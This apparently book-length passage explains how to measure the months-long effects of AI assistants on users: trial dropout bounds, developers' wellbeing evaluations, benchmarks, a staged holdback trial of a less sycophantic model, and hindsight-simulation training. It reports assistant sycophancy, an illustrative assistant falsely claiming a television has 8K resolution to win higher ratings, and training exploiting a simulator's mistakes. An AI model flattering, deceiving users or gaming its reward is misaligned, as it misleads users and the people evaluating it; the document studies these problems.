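Among those who took the test, students who gave up the assistant scored 10 percentage points higher than those who kept it. But 40 students had dropped out of the group that gave it up, compared with 20 from the other group. The students who struggled most without the assistant may have been the ones who dropped out, which would raise the average score of those who remained.

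Researchers can find out how much this could matter by filling in the missing results in the most extreme ways. In the worst case for giving up the assistant, all 40 of the missing students in that group would have failed and all 20 in the other would have passed:

96/200 − 110/200 = 48% − 55% = −7 points.

In the best case, the 40 would have passed and the 20 would have failed:

136/200 − 90/200 = 68% − 45% = +23 points.

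The data alone are therefore compatible with anything from a 7-point loss to a 23-point gain, before allowing for chance. For a yes-or-no outcome, the width of this range is always the sum of the two dropout rates, here 20% + 10% = 30 points. The same method is almost useless for the Claude panel, where 72% of participants dropped out. If 75% of the people who came back had agreed with some statement, the true figure for everyone who took part in March could be anywhere from 21% to 93%.

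The economist David Lee proposed a narrower range in 2009. It requires assuming that anyone who would stay in the study without the assistant would also stay with it. The group that kept the assistant then contains about 20 additional students who took the test only because they had the assistant. Researchers can't identify these students, so they calculate the pass rate among the other 160 for the two extreme cases. It is 44% (70/160) if all 20 passed and 56% (90/160) if all 20 failed. The advantage of giving up the assistant is then between 4 and 16 points, a range that no longer includes zero. This result applies only to students who would have stayed in the study whichever group they were in, and the assumption fails if some students quit because they were allowed to keep the assistant and found the study pointless.

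Loneliness scores have no pass mark, so for the removal trial it is more natural to ask how unusual the people who dropped out would have to be to change the result. If the fall of 0.10 SD is the difference between the groups among people who completed the trial's last survey, and those who left the two-week group got no benefit from their break, the average effect would drop only to about 0.09 SD. To bring it to zero, those who left the one-day group would also need to have become about a third of an SD less lonely than those who stayed. That would be a large change in two weeks, but a much smaller one would make the result statistically insignificant, because the confidence interval comes close to zero.

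Zhao and colleagues used statistical modelling to handle the missing answers and, as a check, gave more weight to people who resembled those who had left. Both methods work if people left for reasons related to things the researchers had recorded, such as age or loneliness at the start, but not if they left because of something during the fortnight that no survey picked up, such as a bereavement.

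It is better to lose fewer people in the first place. A trial can pay both groups equally for the final survey and make that payment the largest. An extra $20 for each of 625 people would cost $12,500. Researchers should also keep surveying participants who break the rules. A student who secretly goes back to her AI assistant in the third week has left the treatment, but she can still take the test in May. If students agree at the start, a university can also obtain exam marks from its own records without needing their cooperation on the day.

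Researchers can also hold a trial run before random assignment. Everyone goes without AI for a day and fills in a few surveys, and the researchers assign only those who complete the surveys. People who would have quit early drop out before they can unbalance the groups, but the results then describe a more patient set of users.

When people leave anyway, researchers can pick some of them at random and make a serious effort to reach them. Suppose the university chooses 20 of the 40 students missing from the group that gave up the assistant, offers each $100 to take the test, and persuades all 20. If 6 pass, it can estimate that about 12 of the 40 would have passed, so the whole group's pass rate would be (96 + 12)/200 = 54%. If it does the same with 10 of the 20 missing from the other group and 4 pass, that group's rate would be (90 + 8)/200 = 49%. The follow-up would cost $3,000 and reduce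 the estimated advantage of giving up the assistant from 10 points to 5.

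## Adding months-long outcomes to alignment evaluations

The alignment evaluations that AI developers publish with a new model check whether it behaves as intended, for instance whether it deceives or flatters people. The results go into a system card or model card, a document that accompanies the release. These tests mostly grade the model's replies, so developers seldom have to track down missing participants before a release, as researchers routinely do in a six-month study. To learn whether users are better off months later, a developer would have to add human participants to the tests and follow them for that long.

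### How developers test wellbeing now

Anthropic tested long conversations with simulated users for its system card on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two editions of one model. Policy experts wrote personas with aims and tactics, an older Claude model played them, and Anthropic graded each conversation against a rubric. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model responded appropriately throughout in 60% of cases (±14 points) without a system prompt and in 94% with the claude.ai system prompt.

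Some of the grading relies on assumptions about users. Anthropic counted it as an improvement that the model was less likely to present itself as a confidant, because this may encourage people to consider other sources of support. That is a reasonable guess, but someone would have to follow real users to check it.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80%. One of the new tests looks for replies that breach OpenAI's policies on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. A language model grades the replies. OpenAI built the tests around cases that earlier models had handled badly, so, as it notes, the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The drop in bad replies is good news, but the tests don't measure how many people became less attached.

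Anthropic also tests whether Claude can change course after a conversation has gone wrong, by having it continue real conversations about mental health struggles that users have shared anonymously through a feedback button. The person who wrote the original messages never sees the new reply. The company's most comprehensive alignment test runs on thousands of simulated scenarios, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

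Google DeepMind's *Model cards* describes the company's cards as overviews of how a model was designed and evaluated. The card for Gemini 3.8 Flash (2026) is meant to cover known limitations, mitigations and safety performance, all of which describe the model rather than its users. All three companies have followed people for longer in studies such as Google's tutoring trial, the four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, and Anthropic's panel, but they published those as research, separately from their release tests.

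Li and colleagues warn that a system may be unsafe for sustained use even if every sampled reply is acceptable. They imagine someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer acknowledges the user's distress and offers a plausible explanation of events, and a reviewer would pass every one. Over several weeks, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts, and the user finds it harder to consider any others. Li and colleagues present this as a possibility to investigate and give no evidence that it is common.

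OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in the company's broader alignment tests, cautioning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Benchmarks for wellbeing and agency

Outside groups have built tests that address long-term benefit more directly. HumaneBench, released by Building Humane Technology in 2025, gives models about 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight. Other language models score the replies on principles that include respecting the user's attention, strengthening people's abilities and putting long-term wellbeing first. The benchmark tests each model's default behaviour, its behaviour when instructed to prioritise these principles, and its behaviour when instructed to disregard them. About two thirds of the models became actively harmful when instructed to disregard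 the principles. This result is useful for evaluating a model that other companies will build products on, because those companies write their own instructions.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an assistant supports people's control over their own lives. It scores six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries. Language models write the users' messages and grade the answers. Overall, the assistants showed low to moderate support for agency. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding value manipulation, a weakness that a single total would not have shown.

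These benchmarks are cheap enough to run on every candidate version, and they can detect an assistant that never asks what the user is trying to do. But their scores depend on theories about what helps people. An assistant can earn full marks for encouraging learning even if Ines scrolls past the explanation it offers, and for maintaining social boundaries even if the widower still doesn't phone his sister.

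A clear difference in behaviour can also leave an outcome unchanged. In the three-week sycophancy trial, intellectual humility did not differ, but satisfaction with other people did. No benchmark of replies would have shown which of the two would be affected.

### A staged test of a less sycophantic assistant

Suppose a developer has trained a version of its model that is less inclined to take the user's side, and wants to know whether it is better than the current version for people who seek personal advice. Before collecting any data, the developer chooses a main outcome and when to measure it. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions after three months is a sensible choice, because the three-week trial found a possible harm there. The developer also lists a few secondary outcomes, such as loneliness, whether users settled the quarrel they asked about, and whether they regret how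 they handled it.

| Stage | People | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tests before release | A few dozen to check grades | Whether the versions differ enough to be worth testing on users |
| Paid panel for six weeks | 510 | Whether the new version does marked good or harm |
| Holdback from the day of release | 16,000 | Whether it has a small effect in ordinary use |
| Surveys at one, three and six months | The same 16,000 | Whether to stop early, which version is better, and whether the effect lasts |

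The behaviour tests could use 500 disputes in which independent judges thought the user was wrong and 500 in which they thought the user was right. If the current version takes the user's side in 40% of the first set and the new one does so in 15%, the difference is 25 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 points on either side. That would be more than enough to show that training worked. The second set would show whether the new version merely disagrees with users more often, even when they are right. If it supports only 60% of the users who were right, the developer should fix that before involving anybody else.

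For the panel, the developer recruits adults who expect to discuss a personal problem with an assistant and randomly assigns each person one of the two versions. Participants use the ordinary app, with its memory and standing instructions, because Anthropic's 60% and 94% came from the same model with and without such instructions. By the earlier sample-size rule, detecting a difference of 0.2 SD requires 255 people per group, allowing for a questionnaire at the start and 20% dropout. If the two groups have equal results, the panel rules out a difference of more than about 0.14 SD in either direction.

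That is enough to stop a bad release, but not to show that the new version is better in ordinary use, where people seek advice less often than a paid panel does. Adding another 255 people who use no AI for personal matters would show whether either version is better than using none. With permission, researchers could also question the other person in the quarrel, because no assistant has influenced that person's view of the apology.

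When the new version launches, everyone gets it except a holdback group, which can be small. The developer invites users who have recently asked for personal advice, explains the study and gives those who agree the first questionnaire. Only after that does it choose half of them to stay on the old version. To detect effects as small as 0.05 SD, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the first and last surveys and 40% dropout, the study needs 8,000 people in each half. If 2% of those invited agree, the developer has to invite 800,000.

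Choosing advice-seekers before random assignment avoids two problems. If the developer instead selected people who asked for advice after assignment, the flattering version might lead more people to ask, and the two groups would no longer be alike. If it surveyed all its users, of whom perhaps a fifth seek such advice, an effect of 0.05 SD among advice-seekers would average out to 0.01 SD across the whole sample, and detecting it would take 25 times as many people.

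The survey after one month is mainly a safety check. Established users may miss the old version's flattery at first, so the developer should undo the release only for clear harm, for example a difference that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials. The developer should judge the release mainly on the three-month survey. At six months, the developer can see whether the difference has grown or faded, if the holdback group still has the old version.

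The developer should also write down beforehand what it will do with each result. With 4,800 people left in each group, the confidence interval extends about 0.035 SD on either side of the estimate. A gain of 0.06 SD would justify keeping the new version even if its session ratings were lower. A gain of 0.01 SD would be compatible with no effect, and the developer could reasonably decide on other grounds, such as accuracy. If the new version does 0.06 SD worse, users are losing something that the developer mistook for flattery, and the developer should find out what it is before reducing sycophancy further.

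The cost would be modest by the industry's standards. The panel costs $51,000 at $100 per person, and three follow-up surveys cost at most $480,000 at $10 per response. The steps after the panel would not delay the release.

### Training on delayed ratings

The same outcomes could eventually help train the assistant. The direct way is to ask users to rate a reply again weeks later, as the browser extension BITE does, and fit the reward model to the later rating. Developers would get far fewer ratings this way, and each would reflect luck as well as the quality of the advice. By the time the ratings arrived, the company might also have replaced the model that wrote the replies.

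Exam results and friendships are harder still to use, because many conversations contribute to them. Ines might have 120 conversations over a term and one exam mark in May. If a style of explanation raises her mark by 0.01 SD each time she meets it, researchers who randomised a single explanation would need about 160,000 students in each group to detect the effect. Comparing whole versions of the system is more practical, and researchers can use the result to adjust the rewards, for example by giving less weight to predicted thumbs ratings. However, this gives only one result every few months, whereas training uses many thousands of scores.

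### Hindsight from a simulation

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a faster substitute. Its title stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, and the method works as follows:

1. The assistant advises someone who has to make a choice.
2. The person chooses.
3. A language model simulates what happens next.
4. An evaluator sees these consequences and rates the advice.
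5. Training makes highly rated advice more likely.

In one of the paper's settings, an assistant helps customers choose products. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of those on offer has it. Suppose the assistant claims that one does. The customer expects to be delighted and rates the advice 9 out of 10. Had the assistant admitted the problem and suggested a cheaper set, she would have rated it 5. Once the television arrives, she would give the false claim a 3 and the honest advice a 6. Training on the immediate ratings therefore favours the lie by 4 points, while training on hindsight favours honesty by 3. (The ratings are invented, but the conflict is the one the paper describes.)

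The false claim raises the first rating because that rating is partly a forecast, and the assistant's words can change the forecast but not the television's resolution. Liang and colleagues prove a version of this argument, showing that hindsight reduces the incentive to mislead even when the simulated consequences come from the AI's own model of the world.

The researchers tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses, mostly using language models in place of human evaluators during training. Assistants trained on immediate feedback became more pleasing but less useful. Those trained with simulated hindsight served users better, including in evaluations with human participants. They also did better on later tests of truthfulness outside these settings, which suggests that they had learned something more general than how to do the training tasks.

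All three settings are relatively easy to simulate. A simulator can use a product listing to determine whether a television has 8K resolution, but it has no comparable source for how a husband will take an apology. Suppose apologising at once mends 50% of a certain kind of quarrel and waiting a week mends 60%, but the simulator estimates 80% and 65%. Training will teach the assistant to recommend an immediate apology, which will mend 10 percentage points fewer quarrels than waiting. If the quarrel is with a violent partner, a simulator that predicts most apologies will go well could cause much more harm.

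The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers the incentive to mislead, not the accuracy of the simulation. Training may also teach the assistant to exploit the simulator's mistakes, since advice gets high ratings when the simulator wrongly predicts that it will succeed. And a simulator built from the same model as the assistant probably makes the same mistakes.

The developer can use the panel to check the simulator by storing its forecast for each quarrel that participants bring and comparing it with what the participants report a month later. If the simulator gives 200 quarrels an 80% chance of reconciliation, roughly 160 should end in reconciliation. Simulated hindsight looks ready for use on purchases and restaurants but not yet on marriages, and like any other surrogate, it needs repeated checking against long trials.

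### Models that change every ten weeks

The most practical objection to months-long evaluations is that the model will be replaced before the results arrive. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), about ten weeks after version 5.1. At that pace, two more versions would appear before the six-month survey.

A developer can answer part of the objection by studying behaviours that matter in every version, such as how readily the assistant agrees with users, whether it gives hints or answers, and how warm it is. Researchers can give two or three successive models the same instructions to be more or less sycophantic. If the less sycophantic setting improves the outcome by 0.06, 0.05 and 0.07 SD, it will probably help with the next model too. If the results are 0.06, −0.02 and 0.09 SD, the developer may need to find out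 what else changed between models, though small trials could differ that much by chance.

An AI developer could also run a continuous trial and add new versions of its system to it. In Britain's RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments, for example, hospitals kept enrolling patients while the organisers added new drugs and dropped those that had failed. The developer could enrol people seeking advice every month and randomly assign each person to the newest version or the previous one. It should compare only people who joined at the same time, since those who join in January may be lonelier than those who join in June.

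The results of such comparisons can be added together. If version 2 beats version 1 by 0.04 SD and version 3 beats version 2 by 0.03 SD, version 3 is about 0.07 SD better than version 1. The uncertainty grows with each comparison added, from ±0.035 SD for one to about ±0.05 SD for two. After ten versions the total would be too uncertain to be much use, so the developer should keep one old version running as a fixed point of comparison for as long as it can.

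None of this helps much with a completely new ability. A developer can't use a trial of an assistant that gives advice about a quarrel to predict what will happen when the assistant starts sending the messages itself. For such changes, the developer has to rely on the panel and the one-month survey, and accept that it doesn't know the longer-term effects of what it is releasing.

### Keeping people on the old version

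A company runs a holdback trial because it doesn't know whether the new assistant is better. Some people will object that it is withholding a better assistant from thousands of users for six months, but those users keep the assistant they already had. Developers also release many features gradually, so a holdback adds random assignment and a questionnaire to a delay that some users would have had anyway.

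The objection is right about known dangers. If the new version also fixes bad replies about suicide, both groups should get that fix at once, and the trial should vary only the behaviour whose effects are uncertain. An independent committee should be able to end the trial if the one-month results show serious harm in either group.

A lack of consent would be a better reason to object. In 2012, Facebook altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 users' feeds for a week to see whether their own posts changed. The effects were tiny, but when the results came out two years later, there was a public outcry because the company had relied on its general data policy instead of asking people. Asking for consent will make the sample less typical, since people who agree to surveys may be more conscientious than other users, but it is still worth doing when the questions are about someone's marriage.

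### Privacy over six months

A file linking months of someone's conversations about their marriage to their survey answers about loneliness would be dangerous. Researchers don't need the conversations for the main comparison, only which version of the system each person had and how that person answered the questionnaires. The developer could keep the list of versions under random codes, while a university kept the answers under the same codes and published only group results.

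Without transcripts, though, researchers may learn that a version helped but not why. They can ask willing users to share more. The extension BITE asks for consent in steps. It keeps a user's browsing history on her own computer, and when a follow-up question comes up, it shows her the exact period that would be shared and lets her refuse. Gebreegziabher and colleagues designed it this way because a person can judge a request better when she sees what it covers. A trial could similarly ask for the one conversation about the quarrel rather than six months of chats. The husband in the quarrel has not consented, however, so researchers should remove details that identify him.

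### Developers judging their own products

Companies choose which results to release, as researchers complain in Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Anka Reuel of Stanford told Guo that no independent source can corroborate those results. A developer that runs its own six-month trial could choose a flattering outcome or leave the report unpublished.

Outside groups do test models before release, but the tests are short and mostly concern other risks. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and studied how much the model might speed up AI research. METR said it had not tried to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it.

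Outside researchers can run trials through a developer's programming interface, as several teams in earlier sections did. But the model they test this way lacks the consumer app's memory and standing instructions, and the self-harm results suggest how much those features can matter. Researchers need the company's help to study the product people use.

A 2026 pilot did part of this. Anthropic let Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR design their own studies of Claude conversations from April and May. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance the user was asking for, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The researchers received only the resulting categories and the share of conversations in each, not the transcripts.

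The contracts limited Anthropic's review to privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and let the teams publish unwelcome findings. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the company removed or redacted less than 5% of the reviewed material in each study, mostly descriptions of how people got around its safeguards. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and could not.

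The Stanford lab found that in over half of conversations, people delegated consequential work (tasks that affect others or are hard to undo). They were most likely to do this when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. In nearly three quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. Oxford's early results link Claude's warmth to more positive users, and link its refusals or disagreement to users who pushed back. METR's early results suggest that newer models save more time.

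Nobody could read the conversations, so mistakes in the questions were hard to catch. If a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however trivial. The teams tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but its users are more casual than Claude's, and some questions that had worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's conversations. Anthropic dropped one of Oxford's questions for this reason.

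The pilot had almost no data on what happened after a conversation ended, which is needed to measure long-term benefit. It had no surveys, no tests of users' skills and no record of whether the legal advice worked. Each study drew a fresh sample from one short period, so it could not follow the same person from April to October. The Oxford study could show that users seemed happier when Claude was warm, but not whether the warmth was the cause or how they felt a month later. METR's sample spanned the release of a new model, which allowed a before-and-after comparison, but nobody had assigned the models at random. The pilot also excluded business customers and anyone using Claude through the API.

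Extending the pilot to months-long outcomes would take more than additional funding. Anthropic's privacy case relies partly on each study using different conversations, which makes it hard to combine results and identify someone. The company writes that it would revisit this if it ever supported research that follows people over time. The pilot was also costly and slow. The partnerships began in February, and the first results came out in August.

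The holdback trial avoids the first of these problems because it doesn't require conversation data. Anthropic would have to let an outside team randomly assign 8,000 consenting users to versions, then switch each user to the assigned version and keep them on it for six months. Stanford or Oxford could preregister the outcomes, send the surveys and publish the findings whatever the results.
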